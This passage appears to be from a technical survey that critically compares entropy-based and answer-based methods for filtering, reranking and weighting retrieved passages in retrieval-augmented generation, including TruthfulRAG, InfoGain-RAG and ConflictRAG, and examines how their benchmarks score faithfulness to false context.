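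In another test, the generator received one document containing the answer and four others. Qwen answered 80.3% of the questions correctly when the other four were the retriever's top results and 88.2% when they were random documents. Phi-4 answered 87.0% and 91.4% correctly. Related text that doesn't answer the question evidently hurts accuracy more than unrelated text, which is a good reason to drop passages even when none of them conflict. When only one of the two sets of documents led to a correct answer, mean token entropy identified that set in 64.8% of cases for Phi-4 and 67.4% for Qwen, so scores for whole prompts are less reliable than scores for single documents.

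*CAR* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026), a later paper from the same group as Information Gain Pruning, reorders passages instead of dropping any. It samples ten answers to the bare question and ten with each candidate passage, groups the answers by meaning, and measures stability as the share of answers in the largest group. If the answers to the bare question are already stable, it keeps the original order. Otherwise, it moves passages that raise stability by a set margin to the front, moves passages that lower it by that margin to the back, and leaves the rest in place.

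This time the pool held ten passages and the prompt included only five of them, so reordering could change which ones the generator saw. Averaged over seven starting orders, F1 on 2,728 Natural Questions items still rose by only 0.43 points, from 14.74 to 15.17 on a 100-point scale. The method changed the ranking most when the starting order was poor and hardly at all when a trained reranker had produced it. Song and colleagues warn that a generator can be "stably wrong", and that a method that scores passages one at a time does not systematically capture conflict between them.

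### Relevance ranking and answer quality

Song and colleagues justify their filter partly by claiming that relevance is a poor guide to usefulness. They compared F1 with NDCG, a standard ranking score that is higher when relevant passages come near the top, on the 2,724 labelled items. The query-likelihood method in the table ranks passages by how probable the question is given the passage.

| Method | NDCG, one passage | F1, one passage | NDCG, up to five | F1, up to five |
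|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| BGE reranker | 0.090 | 0.217 | 0.100 | 0.231 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Yes/no question | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.083 | 0.231 |
| Query likelihood | 0.059 | 0.190 | 0.085 | 0.233 |
| Filter, threshold 0 | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
| Filter, threshold 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

The stricter filter has the lowest NDCG and the highest F1 at both budgets. Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between the two measures (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) is 0.11 with one passage and −0.54 with up to five. These results seem to strongly support the claim.

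But the two filters produce most of the effect. An empty prompt gets an NDCG of zero, so a method that withholds passages scores badly almost by definition. Among the five methods that always fill the budget, the correlation between NDCG and F1 is 0.90 with one passage. With five passages it is −0.30, but there the methods present the same passages in different orders, and their F1 scores differ by no more than 0.0034. *CAR* also reports a correlation of 0.93 between gains in NDCG and gains in F1 across its seven starting orders. Relevance appears to be a good guide when a system has to choose a passage, but it doesn't indicate when to supply none.

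### Training a filter on the correct answer

*InfoGain-RAG* (2025), from Kuaishou Technology and Peking University, returns to FilCo's idea of measuring a passage by its effect on the correct answer:

score = p(correct answer | question, passage) − p(correct answer | question)

Like pointwise mutual information, this score separates the two passages from the theory section that changed entropy by the same amount. Passage A, which names Old Trafford, scores +0.35, and passage B, which names Wembley, scores −0.55. A passage that makes the generator confident in a wrong answer must lower the probability of the right one, so it is scored as harmful.

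Simply multiplying the token probabilities would penalise longer answers. The method first averages each token's probability with those of its neighbours. Before multiplying, it raises the smoothed values of the first three tokens to the power 0.48 and those of later tokens to the power 0.40. These exponents reduce the length penalty and give the start of the answer slightly more weight.

A live system doesn't have the correct answers needed to compute the score, so the score is used only to train a reranker. The team retrieved passages for 110,000 TriviaQA questions and computed the scores with Qwen2.5 7B. About 70,000 combinations of question and passage scored above 0.5 and were used as examples of helpful passages. Another 150,000 scored below −0.2 and were used as examples of harmful ones. About 1.2 million scored between −0.05 and 0.05, meaning the passage made almost no difference.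 From these combinations the team drew 88,000 samples to train a reranker with 335 million parameters, which learned both to separate helpful passages from harmful ones and to rank the helpful ones higher.

The cut-offs limit which questions can supply examples. A passage can score above 0.5 only if the correct answer's starting probability was below 0.5, so helpful examples come from questions that were hard for the generator. A harmful example requires a starting probability of at least 0.2. Passage A is true and useful, but it would count as neither because the generator already favoured the right answer.

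In use, the reranker takes only the question and a passage as input. It sorts the 100 passages that Contriever returns, drops those scoring below 0.2, and keeps at most four. If fewer than two reach that score, it keeps two. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted reference. FM2 is a set of claims to verify, and GTE is a commercial relevance reranker with 7 billion parameters.

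| Generator and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain RAG | 52.9 | 36.3 | 32.4 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GTE | 69.5 | 49.9 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, InfoGain-RAG | 72.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o, plain RAG | 57.2 | 37.5 | 31.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o, GTE | 74.4 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o, InfoGain-RAG | 75.4 | 57.2 | 49.2 | 82.2 |

The gains over plain RAG are large and extend to question sets that the reranker never saw in training. However, GTE, a strong relevance reranker, also delivers most of these gains. On TriviaQA, it provides 16.6 of the 19.2 points gained with Qwen and 17.2 of the 18.2 gained with GPT-4o. The new score is best credited with letting a model about one-twentieth the size of GTE do slightly better in most comparisons.

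In a test with six generators on TriviaQA, plain RAG averaged 55.9%, reranking without the threshold averaged 70.1%, and reranking with it averaged 72.9%. Dropping passages with the threshold therefore added only 2.8 points, whereas in Information Gain Pruning at a budget of five, dropping passages produced the whole improvement. This is probably because reranking can help more when it chooses four passages from 100 than when it only reorders five.

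*InfoGain-RAG* also lacks a run without retrieval, but this matters less for its conclusions. The system always supplies at least two passages, so its gains can't come from leaving out all the passages. It is still unclear whether plain RAG was a fair baseline. With plain RAG, Llama 3.1 405B scored 56.7% on TriviaQA and the 8B model scored 55.1%. A model fifty times larger normally knows many more trivia answers, so the retrieved passages may have kept the larger model from using what it knew. If so, some of the improvement would come from undoing harm caused by retrieval.

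Using the correct answer to label training passages protects the labels from confident errors, but the trained reranker must score passages without that answer. It has learned what helpful passages usually look like, and a fluent page with a wrong figure looks much like one with the right figure. Most of the harmful passages shown in the paper nearly match the question. For a question about Aki Hata's birthplace, one gives the birthplace of a comedian called Yoku Hata. Examples like this teach a reranker to check from the text whether a passage is about the right person, but not to tell which of two passages about that person is true. The paper acknowledges that its score can't identify factual errors in documents.

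The need for labels also causes problems when facts change, because an answer key stays fixed after it is written. If a training question asks for the recommended intake of vitamin D and the key gives the 2010 figure, a page with the 2020 figure lowers the probability of the key's answer, so the method labels the page as harmful.

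## Benchmark tests of a filter that keeps passages that make the model less certain

TruthfulRAG uses the opposite rule from Information Gain Pruning. It keeps retrieved text that makes the generator less certain, on the view that such text can correct the generator's mistakes. Liu and colleagues released it in November 2025 and presented it at AAAI 2026.

### From retrieved text to chains of facts

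The program splits the retrieved text into segments, and the generator turns each segment into triples of two entities and the relation between them, such as "Old Trafford – home ground of – Manchester United". The triples from all segments form the knowledge graph.

The program then looks for the parts of the graph that bear on the question. It extracts the question's entities and relations, matches them to the ten most similar entities and the ten most similar relations in the graph, and follows the links from each matched entity for two steps. This gives a large set of paths, which it ranks by how many of the matches they cover:

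score = α · (share of matched entities on the path) + β · (share of matched relations on the path)

The ten best paths go on to the entropy test. Each is written out as text, with short descriptions of its matched entities and relations. The program computes the entropy change ΔH for each path and keeps the path only if

ΔH > τ

The threshold τ is 1 bit for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B, and 3 bits for Qwen2.5 7B. The final prompt contains the question and the paths that passed, but not the original passages.

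These thresholds are high. In the previous section's stadium example, only the passage listing several grounds raised the entropy, by about 0.15 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, TruthfulRAG would drop that passage too.

### Scores on four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues used FaithEval, RealtimeQA, and versions of MuSiQue and SQuAD in which the supplied text contradicts what models learned in training. Plain RAG seems to have meant giving the generator the text supplied with each question, since that text averaged only 259 to 601 tokens. The tests therefore mostly concern conflicts between the supplied text and the model's memory, not contradictions among search results. The table gives the mean accuracy over the four datasets, in percent.

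| Generator | No retrieval | Plain RAG | FaithfulRAG | TruthfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.6 | 68.6 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.9 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2 | 62.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |

TruthfulRAG beat plain RAG in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 3.6 to 29.2 points. Its lead over FaithfulRAG was much smaller, averaging 2.2 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.3 for Qwen and 0.6 for Mistral. FaithfulRAG scored higher in two of the twelve comparisons.

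*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) asks the generator to list the facts relevant to the question, then picks the pieces of the supplied text that most resemble those facts. The generator answers from these pieces, checks whether the answer is reliable, and brings in more of the text if it isn't. This method compares facts in words without measuring entropy, and it does almost as well as a method that does both.

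Liu and colleagues tested whether the difference between TruthfulRAG's and FaithfulRAG's scores with GPT-4o-mini was statistically significant. They ran TruthfulRAG ten times on each dataset and compared its mean score with FaithfulRAG's score. TruthfulRAG's mean was higher by 1.96 points on FaithEval, 0.41 on MuSiQue, 6.20 on RealtimeQA and 0.50 on SQuAD, all with p-values below 0.05. However, because FaithfulRAG had only one fixed score per dataset and all ten runs used the same questions, the p-values show that TruthfulRAG's score is stable from run to run, but not that it would beat FaithfulRAG on a new sample of questions.

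The Qwen and Mistral figures for plain RAG and FaithfulRAG are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published five months earlier. Liu and colleagues apparently copied them, so part of the difference could come from changes in prompts or scoring between the two papers.

### What the benchmarks count as correct

TruthfulRAG's worked example is a MuSiQue question about the Mexican city of Nuevo Laredo. It asks in which territory the owner of a sports complex called Ciudad Deportiva is located. The supplied text places the municipality of Nuevo Laredo in the state of Sinaloa, but the city is actually in Tamaulipas. The path from the municipality through the city to Sinaloa raised GPT-4o-mini's entropy sharply, so the filter kept it, and the model answered "Sinaloa", which Liu and colleagues call the "accurate response".

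The entropy test worked as designed here. It found a claim that conflicted with the model's memory and put it into the prompt. But the memory was probably right and the claim was false. The answer key counted the false answer as correct, so accuracy on such a question measures how faithfully the model follows the supplied text.

The scores without retrieval suggest that this is common in three of the four datasets. On the MuSiQue and SQuAD versions with contradicting text, GPT-4o-mini answered 15.1% and 11.2% of questions correctly from memory, compared with 45.6% and 68.7% on versions without contradictions. The model's knowledge did not change between tests, so the answer keys must account for much of the gap. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model stays faithful to its context even when the context is false, the model's answers from memory matched the key in only 4.6% of cases.

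Zhang and colleagues apply the same standard in their error analysis. They count an answer as an "over-confidence error" when the model relies on its own knowledge and ignores the context, even if the context is false and the answer is true. With plain RAG, such errors made up 13.6% of answers on MuSiQue and 16.4% on SQuAD.

Faithfulness is a reasonable goal when the supplied text is known to be better than the model's memory, as with a company's current price list. But such a benchmark can't show whether a filter makes answers more factual, because a filter that passed every falsehood to the generator would get a perfect score. The benchmark also gives an advantage to any method that makes the generator follow the text. Zhang and colleagues tested several prompts written to do this. With Qwen, the best prompt averaged 73.2% over the four datasets, almost halfway from plain RAG to TruthfulRAG.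 On MuSiQue it reached 78.7%, compared with 79.1% for TruthfulRAG.

### RealtimeQA, the one test of current facts

RealtimeQA asks about recent events, so the model's memory may be out of date and the supplied text is newer. Its answer key matches the facts, so accuracy on this benchmark means factual accuracy.

The set apparently contained only 113 questions, since nearly all the reported percentages are whole multiples of 1/113. The table converts the percentages into numbers of right answers on that assumption.

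| Generator | No retrieval | Plain RAG | FaithfulRAG | TruthfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 76 | 89 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46 | 89 | 95 | 93 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 59 | 87 | 92 |

The improvement over plain RAG is large for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral and small for Qwen. TruthfulRAG and FaithfulRAG differ by seven, two and five questions across the three models, and each leads on at least one model. A score of 85% on 113 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, or four questions. With Qwen, a prompting method called KRE did better than both, with 98 correct answers.

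Liu and colleagues also tested two stronger models on RealtimeQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100 questions correctly with TruthfulRAG and 97 with FaithfulRAG. Qwen2.5 72B answered 95 correctly with TruthfulRAG and 6 with FaithfulRAG. The 6 is almost certainly the result of a technical failure, since the 7B version of the same model got 95 right with FaithfulRAG. Liu and colleagues should not have counted the gap as an improvement. They report no plain RAG score for either model.

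RealtimeQA therefore provides some evidence that the whole system makes answers about recent events more factual. It doesn't test the filter's weak point, which is false text that contradicts a correct memory. In all four datasets the supplied text either contains the truth or defines it, so a rule that favours contradicting text almost never loses accuracy by doing so.

### How much the entropy step adds

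TruthfulRAG replaces the text with a graph and then filters the paths. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to separate the effects of these two changes.

| Version | FaithEval | MuSiQue | RealtimeQA | SQuAD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 61.3 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 68.6 |
| Entropy filter without graph | 64.8 | 78.9 | 83.2 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Graph without entropy filter | 69.3 | 77.8 | 84.1 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
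| Both | 69.5 | 79.4 | 85.0 | 81.1 | 78.8 |

With the graph already in place, the entropy filter adds 0.2, 1.6, 0.9 and 2.9 points, an average of 1.4. The 0.9-point gain on RealtimeQA amounts to one question. Without the graph, the filter improves on plain RAG by 3.5, 6.3, 15.9 and 5.7 points, an average of 7.9.

The gains from the two components overlap heavily. The graph alone adds 8.8 points and the filter alone adds 7.9, but together they add only 10.2. Both may solve the same problem, perhaps by removing distracting text. Another possible reason is that the plain RAG prompt differed from the others, since the paper does not state whether they matched. In the Nuevo Laredo example, the model explains what the context states before answering. If the plain RAG prompt asked only for the answer, some of the gain in every other row would come from the explanation.

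A second measurement in the same experiment suggests that the filter does not select better evidence. Liu and colleagues measured the share of the final context that relates directly to the correct answer. Adding the filter to the graph lowered this share on all four datasets, for example from 2.79 to 2.25 on MuSiQue and from 1.80 to 1.54 on RealtimeQA (apparently in percent). Without the graph, the filter halved the share on RealtimeQA, from 0.47 to 0.23, even though the model answered about 18 more questions correctly. So the filter tended to remove a larger proportion of the text about the answer than of other text.

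One would expect that from the rule. A path that states the answer clearly usually makes a generator more certain, as Hua and colleagues found for whole documents, and TruthfulRAG keeps the paths that leave the entropy higher. It is harder to explain why accuracy rose anyway. Liu and colleagues did not run a control that kept the same number of paths at random, or one that kept those with the lowest entropy change. Either would have been useful, because if it had done as well, the gain would have come from shortening the context.

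They also found that the graph format by itself raised the model's confidence. On all four datasets, GPT-4o-mini gave the correct answer a higher log-probability with structured paths than with ordinary text. They present this as a strength, but it means the first half of the system makes the generator more certain, and the second half then discards the paths that increased its certainty most.

### Supporting paths and empty prompts

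The rule drops every path that confirms the generator's answer, since such a path lowers the entropy. This does little harm if the generator can answer correctly without retrieval. It is a problem when the generator can answer correctly only with the retrieved text, because the entropy then starts high and the rule drops good text for lowering it.

The scale makes this worse. TruthfulRAG's ten-token entropy stops at 3.32 bits, so a high starting value leaves little room for a rise.

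| Entropy without text | Largest possible rise | Threshold 1 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 bits | 3.12 bits | paths can pass | paths can barely pass |
| 0.69 bits (stadium example) | 2.63 bits | paths can pass | no path can pass |
| 2.50 bits | 0.82 bits | no path can pass | no path can pass |

With a threshold of 1, the filter must discard all retrieved text whenever the generator's initial entropy is above 2.32 bits, which is when the generator most needs the retrieved text. With a threshold of 3, the filter must do so whenever the initial entropy is above 0.32 bits.

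The filter would miss even the conflict it is meant to catch. If the generator gives equal probability to its stored answer and the passage's answer, the entropy at the deciding token is exactly 1 bit, but the filter keeps a passage only if entropy rises by more than 1 bit. Averaging over a three-token answer reduces the rise to 0.33 bits. A larger rise requires many plausible tokens at most steps of the answer. For example, an even spread over eight tokens at every step gives an average of 3 bits. That much uncertainty is more likely to come from many ways of wording the answer than from two competing facts.

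The published algorithm has no instruction for when no path passes. Read literally, it sends the generator only the question, and the generator answers from what it learned in training.

The reported scores can't come from that procedure. With Qwen and a threshold of 3, TruthfulRAG answered 73.2% of FaithEval questions correctly, while Qwen answering from memory got 4.2%. So for at least 69% of the questions, the prompt must have contained some retrieved text. Under the formula, each of those questions would have needed a path that took the generator from near certainty to an almost even spread of probability over ten tokens. Either the program measures entropy on another scale, such as a sum over the tokens instead of a mean, or it uses unfiltered text when no path passes the filter. Liu and colleagues don't report how many paths passed.

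The threshold test is puzzling for the same reason. When they lowered the threshold from 3 to 1 in the Qwen experiments, accuracy went from 73.2% to 74.2% on FaithEval, from 79.1% to 78.7% on MuSiQue, from 82.3% to 82.4% on RealtimeQA and from 78.7% to 78.8% on SQuAD. They conclude that the method is robust and needs no careful tuning. But the lower threshold should admit many more paths, since the scale ends at 3.32, so the small changes in accuracy may also mean that the filter has little influence on the answers. That would fit the filter's small gains on top of the graph, although those come from a different model. By contrast, Song and colleagues found a clear peak in performance when they varied the threshold for Information Gain Pruning.

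Using GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on passages guaranteed to be free of conflicts. TruthfulRAG scored 93.2% on MuSiQue and 98.3% on SQuAD, compared with 89.9% and 97.9% for plain RAG and 91.8% and 98.1% for FaithfulRAG. KRE fell to 44.1% and 83.2%, so avoiding a loss of accuracy on such passages is of some value.

The good scores on clean text are not what the stated rule predicts. The model scored 45.6% from memory alone on this version of MuSiQue, so the text must have turned a wrong answer into a right one for at least 47.6% of the questions, and some of that text must have passed the filter. Soudani and colleagues found that uncertainty usually falls when text corrects an answer, and the rule drops any path that lowers uncertainty. The scores are more easily explained if the program often keeps supporting text despite the rule. In that case, they are evidence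 for the graph and not for the entropy rule.

### An independent test with false facts

*Don't Pick a Winner*, from October 2026, tests thirteen methods, including TruthfulRAG, which it runs with the official code. The paper's benchmark, GRACE, pairs 675 questions with facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Each question has four versions, in which the supplied facts are correct, lack a fact needed for the answer, contain a false fact in its place, or contain both the true fact and a false copy of it. The answer key always follows the real world, so GRACE provides the kind of test that the original TruthfulRAG paper lacks.

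The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The closest equivalent to plain RAG is a single prompt with the instruction to answer only from the supplied facts.

| Supplied facts | Qwen3.5 35B, facts only | Qwen3.5 35B, TruthfulRAG | Llama 3.1 8B, facts only | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.1 | 68.0 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
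| Needed fact missing | 35.0 | 32.6 | 23.3 | 26.5 |
| False fact in its place | −66.7 | −70.7 | −18.5 | −58.1 |
| True fact and false copy | 42.7 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 24.3 |
| All | 20.5 | 17.4 | 24.2 | 12.7 |

With Qwen, TruthfulRAG was slightly worse in every row. With Llama, it did better when the facts were correct or incomplete and far worse when one was false. The row with two competing facts is closest to a passage conflict, and TruthfulRAG did worse there with both models. The filter's rule could produce this result. If the model learned the right answer in training, the true fact lowers its entropy and the false version raises it, so the filter would keep the false one.

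Some features of the test put TruthfulRAG at a disadvantage. GRACE supplies separate facts instead of prose, which leaves the graph stage little to do, and its scoring favours models that decline when uncertain. The official code also failed on 183 of the 2,700 Llama items, which were counted as declined. Counting them all as correct would raise the total by only 6.8 points, less than the 11.5-point gap.

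TruthfulRAG with Llama scores 4.8 points higher than the facts-only prompt when the supplied facts are correct and 39.6 points lower when they are false. On a mixture of the two, it would score higher only if more than about 89% of the contexts were correct.

The same paper reports results for TruthfulRAG on ClashEval, where 89% of the passages contain an altered answer. It compares TruthfulRAG with a prompt that also lets the model use its own knowledge, so the baseline is less like plain RAG. With Llama, TruthfulRAG scored 78.1 on unaltered passages and −72.6 on altered ones, while the prompt scored 75.3 and −55.0. By the same calculation, about 86% of the passages would have to be unaltered for TruthfulRAG to match the prompt overall. With Qwen, the two were nearly equal, with TruthfulRAG scoring 86.0 and −70.9 and the prompt scoring 84.6 and −71.7.

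TruthfulRAG did better on a set of 1,000 yes/no questions about housing law, scoring 18.7 to the prompt's 11.4. Qwen's answers without the supplied text were wrong on 60.5% of the questions. The text came from real statutes, although the search found the relevant one for only about 30% of the questions. This suits TruthfulRAG's assumption, since the text is more reliable than the model. But InstructRAG, which has the model write out its reasoning and uses no entropy filter, also scored 18.7.

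### Time per question

TruthfulRAG is slow. Liu and colleagues measured averages of 35 to 62 seconds per question, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 0.4 to 2.6 seconds for plain RAG and 12 to 54 seconds for FaithfulRAG. TruthfulRAG also doesn't reliably shorten the final prompt. With GPT-4o-mini, the context fell from 601 to 255 tokens on RealtimeQA but grew from 259 to 353 on SQuAD. Liu and colleagues report these measurements, along with the significance and threshold tests, only in the extended version of the paper.

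In *Don't Pick a Winner*, TruthfulRAG was more than 70 times slower than a single prompt with both models. It took 5.0 seconds per question with Qwen and 20.4 with Llama, compared with 0.07 and 0.27 for a single prompt. Faster hardware shortens these times but hardly changes the ratio between them. TruthfulRAG called the model 8 times per question with Qwen and 14.5 times with Llama, and its prompts totaled 9,348 and 12,176 tokens, compared with about 300 for a single prompt.

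Building the graph requires generating a list of triples for every segment of text, while a filter without a graph needs only short answers. In Liu and colleagues' results, the version without the graph kept about three quarters of the gain over plain RAG. They did not time this version, but it would probably be more practical.

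## Comparisons with reweighting passages and with direct checks for contradiction

A filter keeps or drops each passage whole, and a dropped passage can't influence any part of the answer. Other systems keep every passage but weight them differently, or compare their claims before the generator answers. Some of these systems also use token entropy, so we can assess whether entropy is a useful signal separately from whether deleting passages is a good way to use it.

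### Weighting passages by entropy

Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, run the generator on all the passages in parallel, with one passage in each copy of the prompt, and merge the predictions at every token. The weight of passage j depends on the entropy Hⱼ of the prediction made with it:

wⱼ = exp(−Hⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−Hₖ/τ)

The merged prediction is the weighted average of the log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour confident predictions. Qiu and colleagues set it to 0.25 for Llama 3 8B and 0.1 for three other models, and at 0.1 the weighting comes close to selection. Suppose the stadium question has two possible answers, and the generator gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 with passage A but 0.6 and 0.4 with a vague passage. At τ = 0.1,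 passage A gets about 115 times the weight of the vague one. The weights are recalculated for each token, so a passage that is useless for the stadium's name can still supply the year it opened.

Passages A and B have the same entropy and therefore the same weight, and the merged prediction is 0.5/0.5. A second step then compares the merged prediction with the model's memory:

score = (1 + β) · log p(merged) − β · log p(without passages)

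This favours tokens that the passages made more likely. It has the same form as the earlier method context-aware decoding, whose formula appears in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026). A model's last layer can give some words a probability close to zero, and subtracting the logarithm of such a number can raise a wrong word's score. Qiu and colleagues therefore take the memory term instead from whichever later layer has the highest entropy.

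If that layer gives Old Trafford a probability of 0.6 and Wembley 0.4, the second step breaks the tie in favour of Wembley. Wembley's probability becomes 0.53 with β = 0.25, the setting for most of the models, and 0.88 with β = 5, the setting for Llama 2 7B. Like TruthfulRAG, the step assumes that retrieved text is more reliable than the model's memory.

The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with plain RAG, in percentage points, over four question sets with 5, 10 and 20 passages.

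| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −9.40 | −8.92 | −0.52 | −2.72 |
| Weights from the retriever's scores | −1.56 | −1.33 | +1.02 | −1.63 |
| Entropy weights | +2.50 | +1.70 | +4.32 | +1.00 |
| Entropy weights and second step | +11.74 | +3.18 | +4.25 | +1.17 |

Weighting passages by entropy scores 3.7 to 11.9 points higher than weighting them equally. This is cleaner evidence that entropy is useful than the filter benchmarks provide, because every question keeps all its passages and the generator never answers without them. Low entropy tends to mark the more useful passages, at least in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where few passages are false.

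Entropy weighting has a smaller advantage over plain RAG. Each copy of the prompt contains at most one passage, so the generator can't process facts from two passages together. With Llama 3 8B, the newest of the four models, entropy weighting did worse than plain RAG on Natural Questions at every number of passages tested (49.5% against 52.3% with twenty passages).

The weights contribute little to the largest gain in the table, 11.74 points. With Llama 2 7B and five passages, Qiu and colleagues also applied the second step to an ordinary prompt containing all the passages. That version scored 41.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 37.6% for the full method and 19.6% for plain RAG. It also outperformed the full method on TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

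Weighting adds little time, since each token took at most 18% longer to generate. It requires the full distribution at every token, and its second step requires access to the model's inner layers, so the method suits models that the operator runs locally. Like a filter that rewards certainty, it fails on a confidently false passage. Qiu and colleagues, who presented the method at the NAACL conference in April 2025, tested it on distracting passages but not on labelled contradictions.

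### Comparing one passage with memory

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, had already used entropy to decide when a contrast with memory is needed. Their method, COIECD, works at single tokens, as CK-PLUG later did. It compares how surprising a candidate token is with the passage, −log p(with), to the entropy of the prediction without the passage. If the two differ too much in either direction, COIECD treats the token as a conflict. At the paper's main setting, the formulas reduce to

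- log p(with) for a token without a conflict, as in ordinary generation
- 2 log p(with) − log p(without) for a token with one

The test prevents some loss of accuracy. On Natural Questions with Flan-T5 3B, applying the contrast at every token lowered exact-match accuracy from 46.0% to 38.9%, while COIECD raised it to 48.8%. But COIECD is designed to make the model follow the passage, so it would also increase the influence of a false passage.

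*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) takes a different approach to memory conflicts. It gives the generator three numbers along with the prompt: how closely the passage matches the question's topic, how factually consistent it is, and how likely the model is to know the answer by itself. Two text encoders, trained on paraphrased, contradictory and unrelated statements, produce the first two. In principle this distinguishes an off-topic passage from one that is on topic but wrong, two cases that can produce the same entropy change. However, the published formula computes the second number by comparing the passage with the question, which usually asserts no facts for the passage to agree with.

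The method detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3 on a set of Wikidata facts the team built, compared with 79.1 for the best alternative. It needs training, but it adds only 0.3% to the model's parameters, and the model keeps 94% of its speed. Using the method with one Google result as context, Llama 3 8B answered 54.8% of Natural Questions items correctly, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best of three other methods.

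Another of the paper's main claims is doubtful. The abstract reports that the method cut the rate at which misleading passages overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 points. The results table marks the corresponding measure as better when lower, but for Llama 3 8B on the first test set it rises from 19.5 with ordinary prompting to 61.9 with the method. Either the table's label is wrong or the method made the problem worse.

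### Checking passages against each other

ConflictRAG compares passages in pairs. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on 3,000 pairs to recognise contradictions. The classifier decides 73% of pairs alone and sends the rest to a language model. This check can detect that passage A names Old Trafford and passage B names Wembley, a conflict that can't be seen from their entropy values when the two are equal.

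The system then handles each type of conflict differently. For a temporal conflict it favours the latest source, and for a conflict of opinion it presents every view. For a factual conflict it ranks the sources using a language model's scores for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. The paper calculates entropy from these scores, not from tokens. If all the sources score about the same on a criterion, the entropy is high and the criterion gets little weight, because it can't help to choose between them. Authority and recency received the largest weights. The ranking picked the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 53.4% for a random choice.

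Wang and colleagues also tested a baseline that deletes passages. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to choose a consistent subset of the passages and gives only that subset to the generator. An NLI model classifies whether one text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. Another baseline keeps all the passages and uses a single prompt to have GPT-4o-mini find, classify and resolve the conflicts. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

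| Method | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 49.2 | 53.4 | 46.8 |
| Delete contradicting passages | 57.8 | 61.5 | 55.1 |
| One prompt that resolves conflicts | 63.1 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

Deletion scored about eight points higher than plain RAG, and the prompt that kept every passage scored another four to five points higher. Deletion scored lower than the prompt even though it used a direct check for contradiction, which is better suited to the task than entropy. The judge may have given the last two methods higher scores for their structured answers, since removing the annotations from ConflictRAG's answers lowered its scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points. A similar benefit to the prompt would be too small to reverse the order.

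Treating every conflict as a factual dispute reduced ConflictRAG's accuracy on NQ-Conflict from 71.4% to 63.5%. A filter similarly treats all conflicts alike, so the result supports the earlier argument that removing a source suits only some conflicts.

Detection cost 2.6 cents per question, compared with 6.8 cents when a language model checked every pair of passages. Five passages make 10 pairs and twenty make 190, whereas an entropy filter needs only 21 short runs for twenty passages. When passages conflict with the model's memory, ConflictRAG compares the answers with and without the passages and favors the passages, so it will still produce wrong answers if the retrieved passages are all false.

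### Carrying disagreement into the answer

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) lets the system leave the choice between candidate answers undecided. A small model reads each passage and assigns an amount of evidence to each candidate. The system divides each amount by the total evidence plus the number of candidates, and the remainder is the undecided share. With two candidates, a passage with 8 units of evidence for Old Trafford and none for the other answer gives Old Trafford 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided.

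To combine two passages, the system multiplies their shares. If one passage gives 0.8 to Old Trafford, the other gives 0.8 to Wembley, and each leaves 0.2 undecided, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The system adds 60% of the conflict to the undecided share, which becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42, and divides the other 40% between the answers in proportion to their uncontested support. It answers directly if the undecided share is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is higher.

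| Two passages | Old Trafford | Wembley | Undecided | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both name Old Trafford | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.04 | direct answer |
| One names each stadium | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | disagreement described |
| Neither names a stadium | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | abstention |

The system distinguishes agreement, contradiction and lack of evidence. Unlike Han and colleagues' conflict-aware abstention score, it needs no labels for wrong answers.

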